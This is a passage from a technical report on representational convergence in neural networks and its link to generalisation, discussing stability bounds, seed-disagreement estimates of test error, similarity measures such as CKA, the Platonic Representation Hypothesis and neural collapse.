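$$\epsilon \lesssim \frac{T^{\,s/(s+1)}}{n},$$

where $s$ is $c$ times a limit on how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. With 50,000 examples and a million steps, this gives 0.02 if $s = 1$ but about 5 if $s = 9$ (calculated here), so the guarantee is useful only if training is gentle.

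The researchers also tested the idea on image and text networks. They trained pairs with the same seed on data sets that differed in one random example, and recorded the distance between the weights. The distance grew much more slowly than the theory allows, and often rose along with the generalisation gap. Halving the step size typically cut the gap by about half. These results suggest that real training is more stable than the bound implies. However, longer training would increase both the distance and the gap, so their rising together is weaker evidence than the theorem.

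Uniform stability is too strict for networks that can fit any labels, like those Zhang and colleagues trained. If the label of one training picture is changed and the network is retrained, it learns the new label, so its error on the picture with the old label goes from 0 to 1. Bousquet and Elisseeff similarly concluded that their method gives no good bounds for learners that only minimise training error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes much of the modern theory as using weaker notions of stability, some of which depend on the actual data. With those, a network could be stable on real labels but not on random ones.

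Stability also limits only the gap between training and test error, not test error itself. A classifier that gives every picture the same label is perfectly stable, even if its test error is high. Stability doesn't require runs with different seeds to agree, either. A learner that ignores its data and picks a function at random is just as stable, since changing a training example doesn't affect its average loss, but its runs may have nothing in common.

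### A lookup table that always agrees with itself

Agreement between seeds doesn't guarantee a small gap either. Suppose a learner stores every training picture with its label and answers "aeroplane" for any other picture. It uses no randomness, so every run on the same data gives the same answers. With ten equally common classes and no test pictures in the training set, its training error is zero and its test error is 90%. Hardt and colleagues mention such memorising learners as the reason their bounds have to be specific to SGD.

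The table below shows how often two such learners give different answers (worked out here from the definitions):

| Runs compared | Tested on | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, different seeds | Any picture | Never |
| Separate training sets | New pictures | Never |
| One training picture replaced | The picture that only one learner saw | 90% |

Only the last comparison reveals the gap. Even agreement between networks trained on separate training sets doesn't imply low test error if the agreement is measured on new pictures. Bousquet and Elisseeff have a weaker condition, hypothesis stability, which requires only that removing a training example barely changes the average loss on new data. The lookup table meets this condition, but their theorem only bounds the difference between the test error and the leave-one-out error, which comes from testing each training example on a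 learner trained without it. The lookup table's leave-one-out error is also 90%, so the theorem holds without guaranteeing low test error.

If the learner had hidden layers, those layers would also match perfectly across seeds, so a study that measured their similarity on test pictures would find complete convergence.

### Disagreement as an estimate of test error

Real networks with different seeds do disagree, and how often they disagree is informative about their test error. Two networks that are each wrong on a share $\epsilon$ of inputs could disagree on any share from 0 to $2\epsilon$. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) found that networks trained on separate data sets disagree on about $\epsilon$ of inputs. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that this is still approximately true when both networks train on the same data. One can therefore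 estimate test error without test labels by training a network twice with different seeds and measuring how often the two copies disagree.

In one experiment they trained ResNet-18 image classifiers on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, with these averages over 100 models:

| What differed between the runs | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
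| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the data only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

They also varied settings such as width, depth and batch size, and disagreement tracked the resulting changes in test error. Across all the networks, disagreement generally accounted for more than 85% of the variation in test error. This fell to about 70% when they looked separately at networks trained with and without altered copies of the images. Disagreement even estimated test error tolerably well for networks that trained on only 2,000 images and were wrong more than half the time.

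Jiang and colleagues explain the match by calibration. Suppose a share $q$ of all possible runs label a certain picture a cat, and the rest label it a dog. The collection of runs is calibrated if, among all the pictures with the same $q$, a share $q$ really are cats. Two random runs disagree on such a picture with probability

$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q).$$

A random run is wrong about a cat with probability $1-q$ and about a dog with probability $q$. Since a share $q$ of the pictures are cats, its error rate is $q(1-q) + (1-q)q$, which is also the rate at which two runs disagree. For example, if 80% of runs say "cat" and 80% of the pictures are cats, two runs disagree 32% of the time and a random run is wrong 32% of the time. If only 60% of the pictures are cats, two runs still disagree 32% of the time, but the error rate is 44%.

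The result holds for any number of classes and requires only a weaker form of calibration, averaged over the classes. If calibration is imperfect, expected disagreement and expected test error differ by at most the calibration error. In the experiment above, the calibration error was 0.04 to 0.05 when the training data differed and about 0.10 when they were the same. Disagreement and test error differed by about 0.01 and 0.03 respectively, so the bound holds but is loose.

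When all runs agree, $q$ is always 0 or 1, so calibration requires every answer to be right. The lookup table gives the same answers in every run and is wrong 90% of the time, so it is as badly calibrated as a learner with that error rate can be. Inferring that networks are accurate because they agree requires assuming that they aren't all wrong together, which is what is in doubt.

Kirsch and Gal (2022) develop this objection in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*. They show that expected disagreement is the error rate one would expect if the ensemble's own probabilities were correct. Calibration means that those probabilities are correct in the relevant sense, so the result follows almost immediately. But checking calibration on new data requires labels, which could be used to measure the test error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their paper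 after seeing a draft of the objection, though they think it may be safe to assume calibration when the new data resemble the training data.

Kirsch and Gal also tested whether calibration can be assumed, using 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration got worse as they included inputs on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10, which adds pictures from another source. Test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so calibration doesn't fully explain the relationship.

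Their proof also shows that the theorem isn't specific to agreement between networks, since it applies equally to a single network that outputs probabilities, if one draws two answers at random from the same output. The correlation doesn't mean that making networks agree would make them more accurate. If two runs use the same data, seed and order, their disagreement falls to zero (apart from small hardware effects), but neither generalises any better.

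### Agreement on unfamiliar data

Calibration is hardest to assume when the test data come from a different source than the training data. Jiang and colleagues studied this case with PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. They trained networks on one kind of picture and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched test error except when the networks were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

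Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that agreement between networks can help predict their accuracy on unfamiliar data even when disagreement doesn't equal error. When they plotted the agreement of pairs of networks on unfamiliar data against their agreement on familiar data, the points often lay on a line, and the accuracies of the individual networks lay on nearly the same line. Suppose one pair's agreement falls from 95% on familiar data to 80% on unfamiliar data, and another's falls from 90% to 70%. The line through these points predicts that a network with 92% accuracy on familiar data will have 74% on unfamiliar data. Predictions made this way were more accurate than those of existing methods that don't use labels. Baek and colleagues don't claim that the pattern is universal, and they leave its explanation to future work.

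Error bounds based on disagreement between networks can also be too low. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) compared three versions of one such bound for CIFAR-10 classifiers. On a newer set of similar pictures, the actual error was 9.3%, and all three bounds were above it, at 15% to 29%. After an adversarial attack at a rate of 50%, the error rose to 35.7%, but the bounds barely changed and were all below it.

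Agreement between two networks can guarantee low test error if one of them is already known to be accurate, which is the idea behind *Bound to Disagree* (2026). If a simpler model has a proven error of at most 12%, and a large network disagrees with it on 3% of inputs, the large network's error is at most 15%. The simpler model's bound has to be proved by other means, because agreement only transfers a guarantee from one model to another.

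The earlier work does not explain why networks agree. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) criticises it for giving no conditions under which independently trained models will agree.

### From similar representations to similar predictions

The results so far concern outputs, whereas representational convergence concerns hidden layers. To get from one to the other, one needs an assumption about the readout, the part of the network that turns a representation into an answer. Suppose two networks represent an input as $h_A(x)$ and $h_B(x)$ and share a linear readout $w$ whose length is at most $B$. Then

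$$|w\cdot h_A(x) - w\cdot h_B(x)| \le B\,\lVert h_A(x)-h_B(x)\rVert.$$

If the representations are within 0.01 of each other and $B = 5$, the outputs differ by at most 0.05. Without a limit on $B$, a tiny difference between the representations could produce a large difference between the outputs. If the loss changes by at most $\rho$ per unit change in output, the two losses differ by at most $\rho B$ times the distance between the representations.

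If replacing one training example moves the representation of every input by at most $r$, and the readout stays fixed, the generalisation gap is at most $\rho B r$ on average (an inference made here from the stability theorem). As before, the comparison has to be between networks trained on different training sets, not networks trained from different seeds.

In practice, training changes the readout too. Bousquet and Elisseeff provide a bound for the case in which the representation stays fixed and only the readout depends on the data. Suppose training minimises the average of a convex loss plus $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$, and no representation is longer than $\kappa$. Removing one of the $n$ examples then changes the loss on any input by at most

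$$\frac{\rho^2\kappa^2}{2\lambda n}.$$

With $\rho = \kappa = 1$, $\lambda = 0.01$ and 10,000 examples, that is 0.005. This result comes from the penalty on large weights and does not involve a second representation.

Separately trained networks rarely share a readout, and similarity scores don't require them to. If $h_B = -h_A$, linear CKA is 1, but a shared readout without a constant term gives opposite predictions. One has to undo the sign change first, as model stitching does with its trained map, or give each network its own readout.

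Harvey and Lipshutz (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, study the second option. They show that CKA and CCA measure how well the best linear readouts from two representations agree, averaged over many possible tasks. They also show that the Procrustes distance, which is how far apart two representations remain after the best rotation or reflection, limits how much the best readouts can differ. Similar readouts imply a small Procrustes distance only when the activations vary mainly in a few directions. More generally, networks can have similar outputs without having similar representations, as with the deep linear networks whose outputs were identical.

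A similarity score that averages over tasks can be high even when one layer is useless for the task that matters. Let $u$, $v$ and $w$ be independent features with variance 1, and let one layer have activations $(10u, v)$ and another $(10u, w)$. Their linear CKA is 0.9999 (calculated here), because $u$ accounts for nearly all the variance. If the task is to predict $v$, a readout from the first layer can be exactly right, but no readout from the second can do better than a constant guess. The bounded readout avoids this problem because it depends on the actual distance between the activations, which is large compared with $v$.

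If both layers had the activations $(10u, w)$, they would match exactly, and the two networks would make identical predictions with a shared readout, but neither could predict $v$. Their error would be entirely bias, like that of the five networks that agreed on 7.

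## Do networks that generalise better have more similar representations?

Two networks can have identical representations and both predict badly, so whether networks that generalise better have more similar representations is an empirical question. Most studies find that they do. But researchers produce the better and worse networks by changing the labels, the width, the training data or the length of training, depending on the study, and any of these changes could affect similarity and test error separately.

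### True labels and random labels

Changing the labels gives the starkest contrast, since the same architecture generalises with true labels and only memorises with random ones. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) trained five convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with its true labels and five with one shared set of randomly permuted labels. All ten networks fitted their training labels almost perfectly.

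The researchers compared layers with a variant of CCA. Ordinary CCA gives every pair of matched directions equal weight, but they had found that many directions keep changing long after a network's performance has levelled off, and they took these to be noise. They therefore weighted the correlation $\rho_i$ of each pair by $\alpha_i$, the share of the layer's activations that its direction accounts for. The distance between two layers is then

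$$d = 1 - \sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i.$$

For example, suppose two layers have one direction, which accounts for 90% of the activations, perfectly in common, and nine minor directions that are uncorrelated. The weighted distance is 0.1, whereas the plain average gives 0.9.

The memorising networks were as similar to one another as the generalising networks were in the early layers, but clearly less similar in the later layers. Although the memorising networks had all fitted the same labels, they were no closer to one another in the later layers than to networks trained on the true labels. At the output layer, networks within each group necessarily agreed on the training pictures, but only the generalising networks agreed on test pictures.

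Convergence in the early layers can't be sufficient for generalisation, because memorising networks show it too and still guess on new pictures. Convergence in the later layers could still be sufficient, since memorising networks were less similar to each other there than generalising networks were. However, permuting the labels also removes the pattern that makes new pictures predictable, and without a pattern each network presumably stores the training pictures in its own way. All three views of convergence predict the difference in the later layers. The difference also depends on the measure, because neither cosine nor Euclidean distance showed one between the two groups. Even the generalising networks were quite far apart in their later layers.

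Comparing networks that were all trained on true labels would be more informative, and Zhang, Raghu and colleagues (2021) made a small comparison of this kind in *Pointer Value Retrieval*. Each input was a row of eleven digits. The first digit points to a window further along the row, and the answer is the sum of the digits in that window, modulo 10. If the window contains 6, 1 and 8, the answer is 5. Some runs learned this quickly and did well on new rows, while others learned slowly and did badly, although both groups reached 100% accuracy in training.

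In both architectures tested, CKA scores were higher between two fast learners than between a fast learner and a slow one. This was true even on the slow learner's own training data, where it got every answer right, so accuracy alone does not explain the difference in representation.

But the researchers reported only these two pairs for each architecture and did not compare two slow learners, so it is unclear whether the good networks were especially alike or whether any two networks that solve a task in different ways look different. If two slow learners also matched, similarity would show that networks had found the same solution, but not that the solution was good.

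### Width and learning rate

Morcos and colleagues also varied the width of their networks, from a quarter to seven times the standard number of filters per layer, and trained five networks at each width. Wider networks were more similar to one another and more accurate. Across pairs of networks, the correlation between distance and test accuracy was −0.96. Morcos and colleagues had computed the distances on training data, so they suggested that one might use them to predict test accuracy without a validation set.

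This is the strongest correlation in this literature, but almost any two quantities that change steadily with width would correlate about as strongly. The logarithm and the square root of the thirteen widths in the experiment have a correlation of 0.97 (calculated here), and neither causes the other. One would have to compare networks of the same width but different similarity to find out whether similarity matters apart from width.

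The researchers compared 128 randomly chosen filters from the final layer of every network, whatever its width, so that wide layers would not score higher merely by having more units. They expected this sampling to make the wide networks look less similar, if anything.

Their third experiment kept the width fixed. They trained 200 networks of identical shape with various learning rates and compared the eighth layer of every pair. The networks fell into five clusters, which corresponded to the learning rates, and one cluster was very different from the other four. All the networks had similar training loss, and many had similar test accuracy. Networks can therefore have different representations and still be about equally accurate, and the learning rate determines which kind of representation they reach.

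### Joining two networks

Model stitching seems a more direct test, because it shows whether one network can use what another computes. Huh and colleagues review several such studies. Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) joined a network trained on ImageNet to one trained on Places-365, a dataset of scene photographs, and the hybrid performed well. Early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. Bansal and colleagues (2021), who described the Anna Karenina scenario, found that networks trained without labels stitch well to networks trained with them. They argued that stitching reveals similarities that CKA misses.

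However, stitching is partly circular as evidence about generalisation. Suppose the early layers of a poor network give cats and dogs the same activations. No hybrid built on those layers can tell cats from dogs, however good its late layers are. The early layers of two good networks both preserve the distinction, so the small trained map only has to translate between two ways of encoding it. Good networks will therefore tend to stitch well because they preserve the distinctions the task needs, even if the rest of their geometry differs.

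### Seventy-eight vision models

Huh and colleagues tested many more models for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They measured how well the representations of 78 vision models transfer to the 19 classification tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), which range from natural photographs to specialised images. For each task, they trained only a linear readout and left the model unchanged. They counted a task as solved if a model reached at least 80% of the best accuracy among the 78. Transfer to new tasks is a broader kind of generalisation than test accuracy on the original task.

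They then grouped the models by performance on the benchmark and measured the average mutual nearest-neighbour score between models in each group, using ten neighbours and 1,000 photographs from Places-365. Models that solved more tasks had more similar representations.

The weak models also had more varied training. Sixty of the 78 were residual networks trained to match altered copies of the same image, and these differed mainly in their training images, some of which were synthetic patterns rather than photographs. A network that has seen only one kind of artificial texture will probably transfer badly and represent the similarities between photographs in an unusual way. The strongest models are likely to have had similar training data and architectures. We would therefore expect this pattern if training data affected transfer and representational similarity independently.

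Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models from three families. They gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to the vision model and the captions to the language model, then recorded the highest similarity score over all pairs of layers. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models more closely, in a roughly linear relationship. Language models that better matched DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, also did better on common-sense questions and school mathematics, though mathematics scores improved only at higher levels of similarity.

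Model size is the obvious alternative explanation, because larger language models are better at arithmetic and other tasks and also have representations more similar to those of the vision model DINOv2. Resembling a vision model is unlikely to make a language model better at arithmetic.

The best score between a vision model and a language model was only 0.16, meaning that on average they agreed on 1.6 of each item's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Sharing a coarse classification of the pictures would be enough to produce this score. If both models sorted the 1,024 items into the same 16 equal groups and placed them at random within each group, each item would have 63 possible neighbours, and the expected score would be 10/63, or 0.16 (calculated here). The real models may agree in a different way.

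This also suggests that similarity should rise with performance because good predictions would produce it. Any two models that can tell buildings from animals will put buildings near buildings and animals near animals, so they will share more neighbours than two models that can't.

### How much similarity arises by chance

Huh and colleagues had first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. Changing the measure after a weak result makes it easier to find a trend by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, tests both kinds of measure more carefully and still finds the trend in nearest neighbours.

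Their first concern is width. It might seem that two unrelated representations should have a CKA score near zero, but with a limited number of inputs some of their many directions will correlate by accident. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shows that the size of this effect depends on the number of units $d$ relative to the number of inputs $n$. If both layers are pure noise with independent units, the expected score is roughly

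$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{d}{n+d}$$

In the experiments with pictures and captions, the ratio of $d$ to $n$ ranged from 0.19 to 8. Calculated from the definition, the score for pure noise would be about 0.16 at the lowest ratio and 0.89 at the highest. Units in real networks are correlated with one another, which reduces the effect, but wider models still score higher by chance. This also inflates the scores of models that really do share something. The chance level of the mutual nearest-neighbour score depends on the number of neighbours and inputs, not on the width.

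Depth adds to the problem, because researchers usually report the highest score over all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 40-layer models have 1,600.

The researchers correct for both effects with the same kind of shuffled baseline that You et al. use. In simulations with unrelated representations, the corrected scores stayed at zero regardless of width or depth.

They then repeated the comparison of Huh and colleagues with 204 pairs of vision and language models. For each measure, they calculated how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's performance, before and after correction:

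| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in correction for sample bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The first three measures are global, meaning that they use all pairs of inputs, and they lose much or all of their trend. Gröger and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent global convergence was due to width and depth. A correlation of 0.45 is still moderate, but the 204 pairs involve only twelve language models, so they provide less evidence than 204 independent pairs would. The version of CKA in the second row already allows for width, so its remaining trend of 0.65 presumably came mostly from the search over layers.

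All 204 pairs were more similar than chance on both kinds of measure, so the correction doesn't show that the models are globally unrelated. It mostly removed the tendency for better language models to be globally more similar to vision models.

The increase in agreement is also limited to which items are neighbours. When the researchers used a version of CKA sensitive to exact distances between nearby items, raw scores were close to 1 but corrected scores were close to zero. The trend was clearest with ten neighbours and flatter with 100. Videos and their descriptions showed a similar pattern if the video model was large enough.

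*The Concept of Representation in ML* connects this result to the disjunction problem, a long-standing puzzle about what fixes the content of a representation. If a mental state occurs in response to both horses and cows seen in the dark, why does it represent horses and not "horse or cow in the dark"? The paper suggests that some of the reported alignment may come from the growing number of accidental correlations available to larger models, and so may not show convergence on reality. That describes the global scores fairly, but not the local ones, which hardly changed when the accidental part was removed. Shi and colleagues are more cautious about the global scores and regard the question as unsettled.

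Better language models still share more neighbours with vision models after the correction, so the correlation is not an artefact of width or depth. But the models also differ in size and training, and either could improve both prediction and neighbour agreement.

### Agreement in the first epoch

Following networks through training gives some information about the order of events. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, did this with four convolutional image classifiers and several other kinds of model. They used three families of measures, which differ in how one network's activations may be transformed to match another's:

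| Family | Permitted transformation | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Any linear map | The layers contain similar information |
| Procrustes | Rotation and reflection | The layers have similar geometry |
| Permutation and soft matching | Reordering the units, or a softer version of it | Individual units correspond |

The score is the correlation between the two sets of activations on held-out data, after the best permitted transformation. Rotations matched the networks nearly as well as arbitrary linear maps. Reordering the units matched them less well, but still much better than chance. In the convolutional networks, randomly rotating one network's activations before reordering nearly always reduced the match, so the runs agreed to some degree on individual units. In vision transformers, the random rotation made no difference.

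As in the older studies, similarity was highest in the early layers and declined with depth. Training increased it most in the deeper half of the network, where the average Procrustes score was about six times that of untrained networks, so architecture alone can't explain the similarity there. In the shallower half, the average was about two and a half times that of untrained networks, but the early convolutional layers changed little, and some became less similar.

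Most of this increase in similarity happened during the first epoch (one pass through the training data), while accuracy continued to rise for many epochs. The same happened in vision transformers and in networks trained without labels. The clearest case is Pythia-160m, a small language model. Separately trained copies were most similar after about 8 to 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Their similarity then levelled off or fell slightly, while their predictions kept improving up to 300 billion tokens.

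Kapoor and colleagues take this as evidence against the contravariance principle and the multitask hypothesis, according to which networks agree because few representations allow high accuracy. If that were the reason, one would expect agreement to keep growing as accuracy approached its peak. They attribute most of the convergence to image statistics, architecture and the early dynamics of training.

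The timing is also a problem for the view that convergence explains generalisation. Pythia's similarity peaks after about 3% of the training text, so increasing similarity can't explain why its predictions improve over the remaining 97%. Early convergence could still be a precondition for later improvement. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which resetting or shuffling a network's weights during its first few hundred steps severely reduced its final accuracy. But resetting the weights disrupts everything the network has learned, including whatever it has in common with other networks, so the experiment doesn't show that losing the common part caused the drop.

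There are two reasons to be cautious about the timing itself. First, the measures may have missed later changes, as the researchers acknowledge. Similarity scores depend mostly on the directions in which activations vary most, so a network might refine a small but important feature with little effect on its score. Second, an epoch of ImageNet contains over a million pictures, from which a network can learn a good deal of its task, and the researchers did not measure when in the first epoch the agreement appears. The timing therefore does not justify their description of the cause as "independent of task optimization".

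The random-label result is also hard to explain if the statistics of the images are the main cause of convergence. The two groups of networks that Morcos and colleagues compared had the same images and the same architecture, yet only those trained on true labels had similar representations in their later layers. Possibly the memorising networks also converged at first and then drifted apart as each began to store individual images. Measuring the similarity of such networks after every epoch would test this. If they did converge early, that would confirm that early convergence doesn't depend on the labels and show that it doesn't guarantee generalisation.

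### Unfamiliar pictures

Kapoor and colleagues also showed their ImageNet classifiers 17 sets of altered or unusual pictures. The early layers of separately trained networks matched about as well as on ordinary pictures, but the deeper layers matched less well. The networks were more similar on the sets where they were more accurate. This correlation was weak in the first layers and grew stronger with depth.

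This result shows that a given pair of networks is more alike on the pictures it handles well, which at first sight is what the convergence hypothesis predicts. But every comparison uses the same networks and changes only the pictures, so the result can't show that networks with more similar representations generalise better than others.

Much of this relationship may reflect agreement between the networks' outputs. The layer before the output contains almost everything the network uses to choose its answer, so activations there must point towards the same class when two networks both label a picture correctly, and must differ when they make different mistakes. Jiang and colleagues had already found that networks disagree more where they make more errors, so similarity in the last hidden layers should track accuracy too. In the early layers, where activations are further from the answer,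 the relationship nearly vanishes.

The finding limits what counts as convergence, because two networks can match closely on ordinary photographs and still respond differently to a sketch or a distorted picture. Similarity on the ImageNet test set is therefore weak evidence of similarity on other kinds of pictures, particularly in the layers that determine the answer.

### The geometry of a single network

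Researchers also predict test accuracy from a single network's representation, without comparing it to another network's. They measure, for example, how tightly the members of each class cluster, how far apart the classes are, or how many dimensions the activations occupy. Such properties are plausibly informative about accuracy. If classes are compact and well separated, a new picture that lands slightly off its expected position will still be on the right side of the boundary.

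Success at this kind of prediction would show that the form of a representation matters for generalisation, but not that networks converge. Suppose two networks sort 1,000 pictures into ten equal classes, with each class in a tight cluster and the clusters evenly spaced. Their class separation scores would be the same, and their CKA would be close to 1. But if each network arranged the pictures within a class independently, their mutual nearest-neighbour score with ten neighbours would be only 10/99, or about 0.10 (calculated here). Class separation can thus predict the accuracy of both networks without showing whether their representations are similar within classes.

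Generalisation is more closely linked to convergence when networks converge on a canonical form. Neural collapse, for instance, is a property of a single network, but all networks that reach it have the same arrangement of class means. If networks closer to this form have lower test error, other conditions being equal, one could say that reaching it explains their good predictions. Even then, the compactness of the classes would be what explains them. A network with equally compact classes in an unusual arrangement might predict just as well, and comparing it with a collapsed network would show whether the shared arrangement improves prediction.

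### Making networks agree

All the studies so far changed something else and then measured similarity. A better test of causation would change similarity directly. Morcos and colleagues suggested using similarity as a regulariser, that is, rewarding networks during training for resembling one another, but left this for future work.

Several techniques train one model to match another's representation. In distillation, a small "student" network is trained to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher", and in some versions its hidden activations too. Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, can be trained to match the features of a vision model already trained on a large collection of images. Researchers can also adjust a network so that its similarity scores for objects are closer to people's judgments.

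When training a network to match a teacher's representations or human judgements improves generalisation, the improvement may come from the information the network receives rather than from agreement itself. A teacher has usually seen more data or has more capacity than its student, and its activations contain some of what it has learned. Human judgements contain information about which objects belong together that the network's training set may lack. A student that receives this information should improve, and will also become more similar to its source. If agreement itself helped, matching a network that had memorised random labels should help too, and there is no reason to think it would.

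The bias-variance formula shows that greater agreement between networks can accompany either lower or higher error. Suppose two networks, trained on separate data, each have a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 2, giving an expected squared error of 6, ignoring label noise. If further training makes both predict the average of their original predictions, the variance falls to 1 and the error to 5. This improvement comes from combining information from two training sets, and averaging the original networks' outputs would achieve it without making the networks agree. If both networks instead copied a third with a squared bias of 9 and no variance, they would agree perfectly, but their error would rise to 9. These error figures are this report's own calculations.

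An informative experiment therefore needs to pair a network with one that has no extra information to pass on, such as a network trained on the same data from a different seed, as in the test suggested earlier for Boolean networks. Combining even two such networks can improve predictions, so the pair should be compared with the averaged outputs of two independently trained networks. If training the pair to have similar hidden layers made them generalise better than that average, the similarity would have contributed something beyond the usual benefit of averaging.

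Huh and colleagues made one comparison that is close to an intervention, although they did not design it as one. CLIP is a vision model trained to match pictures with their captions, so its training directly rewards agreement with text. It was more similar to language models than any other vision model they compared. When CLIP was trained further to classify ImageNet pictures, that similarity fell. Further training on a task normally improves accuracy on it, so CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet probably rose at the same time.

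## Convergence without generalisation, and generalisation without convergence

Representational similarity and accuracy can be correlated even if either can occur without the other. Convergence isn't sufficient for generalisation if networks can converge and still predict badly, and it isn't necessary if they can predict well with dissimilar representations. Researchers have found cases of both, though some are weaker evidence than they first seem.

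### Neural collapse on true and random labels

Neural collapse is the clearest example of networks reaching a canonical form. Papyan, Han and Donoho described it in 2020, in image classifiers that they kept training long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training set. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, list its four properties:

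- All training pictures of a class end up with the same last-layer features, called the class mean.
- The class means are equally far from their common centre and as far apart from one another as possible.
- The output weights for each class point in the same direction as its class mean.
- The network assigns a picture to the class with the nearest mean.

In a fully collapsed network with $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means, measured from their centre, is $-1/(K-1)$. Three class means therefore form an equilateral triangle, 120° apart as measured from its centre, and ten are all about 96° apart. This arrangement is the same in every such network apart from rotation and scale, so two networks that have fully collapsed on the same labels would have a linear CKA of exactly 1 on their training images (an inference from the definitions).

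Zhu and colleagues explain collapse with a model that leaves out the input images. They treat the last-layer features of each training example as free variables, as if the earlier layers could produce any features, and minimise the usual classification loss plus weight decay over these features and the output weights. If there are more features than classes, every minimum is collapsed, and at every other point where the gradient is zero, some direction still lowers the loss. Because the model doesn't include the images, it predicts collapse for any labels that a network can fit, including random ones.

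Zhu and colleagues replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one, then trained ResNet-18s and four-layer fully connected networks of various widths. The wide networks memorised the labels and showed neural collapse, while narrower ones made more training errors and collapsed less.

If two wide networks memorised the same random labels, they would therefore have nearly the same last-layer geometry on the training images, and neither would generalise. This follows if each network has the canonical form, though Zhu and colleagues didn't compare networks with one another. Morcos and colleagues, however, found that memorising networks differed from one another in their later layers, perhaps because those networks hadn't trained long enough to collapse.

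Networks trained on true labels can also collapse equally and still differ in accuracy. Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with SGD, with Adam and with L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss. All three runs collapsed, but their test accuracies differed notably. The researchers point out that infinitely many networks give the training images the same collapsed features but treat other images differently.

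### Collapse on new pictures

Papyan, Han and Donoho had suggested that collapse improves generalisation. The obvious defence is that the features of new pictures must collapse too. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) distinguishes two ways this could happen. In strong test collapse, the features of every new picture land on the mean of its correct class. In weak test collapse, they land on one of the class means, but not necessarily the right one.

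Weak test collapse can occur even when a network's answers are random, so it can't explain low test error. Strong test collapse guarantees low test error, but only because it amounts to classifying new pictures correctly. It is also practically impossible as Hui and colleagues define it, because they require collapse at every size of training set, and a network trained on ten pictures would have to classify all others as well as possible.

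It is more useful to ask how far test features collapse. Hui and colleagues measured collapse as the variance within classes divided by the variance between class means, for several architectures and five image datasets. In most cases this ratio fell close to zero on the training images but stayed well above zero on the test images. When they increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the ratio fell on the test images but rose on the training images, so more collapse in training went with worse generalisation. They caution that they stopped training after a finite time, and that with unlimited training the ratio on the training images should reach zero for every size of training set.

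*Neural Collapse* (2022), a review, accepts that strong test collapse is usually too much to expect and recommends tracking the degree of collapse. In one set of experiments it discusses, a fully connected network had a normalised variance of about 1/2 on test data, and assigning each test example to the nearest class mean was about 60% accurate. For a convolutional network, the figures were about 1/4 and 85%. This association is hardly surprising, however, because Hui and colleagues note that features that vary widely within a class make classifications noisy, so any network with a lower test error would tend to have more compact test features.

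Features can collapse in training and still spread out on new data when some training labels are wrong. If a few pictures of trucks are labelled "bird", the network has to separate their features from those of the other trucks, although the pictures look no different. *Memorization-Dilation* (2022) argues that this makes the network less consistent about where it puts similar pictures, so the features of new trucks spread out too. Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, say that collapse helps the final classifier to generalise "if the feature map h generalizes", meaning that the earlier layers already handle new pictures well. This condition leaves most of generalisation unexplained.

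Collapse may even harm transfer to other tasks. Hui and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to separate animals from objects in CIFAR-10, saved it at various points, and then trained each saved copy to recognise eight individual classes. The more collapsed a copy was, the lower its final accuracy. In the extreme case, if five kinds of animal all shared one set of features and five kinds of object all shared another, a classifier using only those features could identify at most 20% of pictures correctly. However, the saved copies also differed in how long they had trained, so collapse may not be the only reason for the decline.

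### Two students of one teacher

Random labels are an extreme case. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Hussaini Umar and Laio give a formula for how similar two networks become on ordinary noisy data. They conclude that this similarity is "decoupled from generalization performance".

Their model has a "teacher" that generates the data and "students" that learn from it. The teacher computes

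$$y = w^*\cdot x + \varepsilon,$$

where $x$ is a random vector with $d$ entries, $w^*$ is a vector of random weights with variance $\sigma_w^2$, and $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. The inputs have a scale that makes the variance of the teacher's signal, $w^*\cdot x$, equal to $\sigma_w^2$ as well. The signal-to-noise ratio is $\mathrm{SNR} = \sigma_w^2/\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Each student is a linear network with one hidden layer, trained from small starting weights on its own $n$ examples until it reaches the minimum of the training loss.

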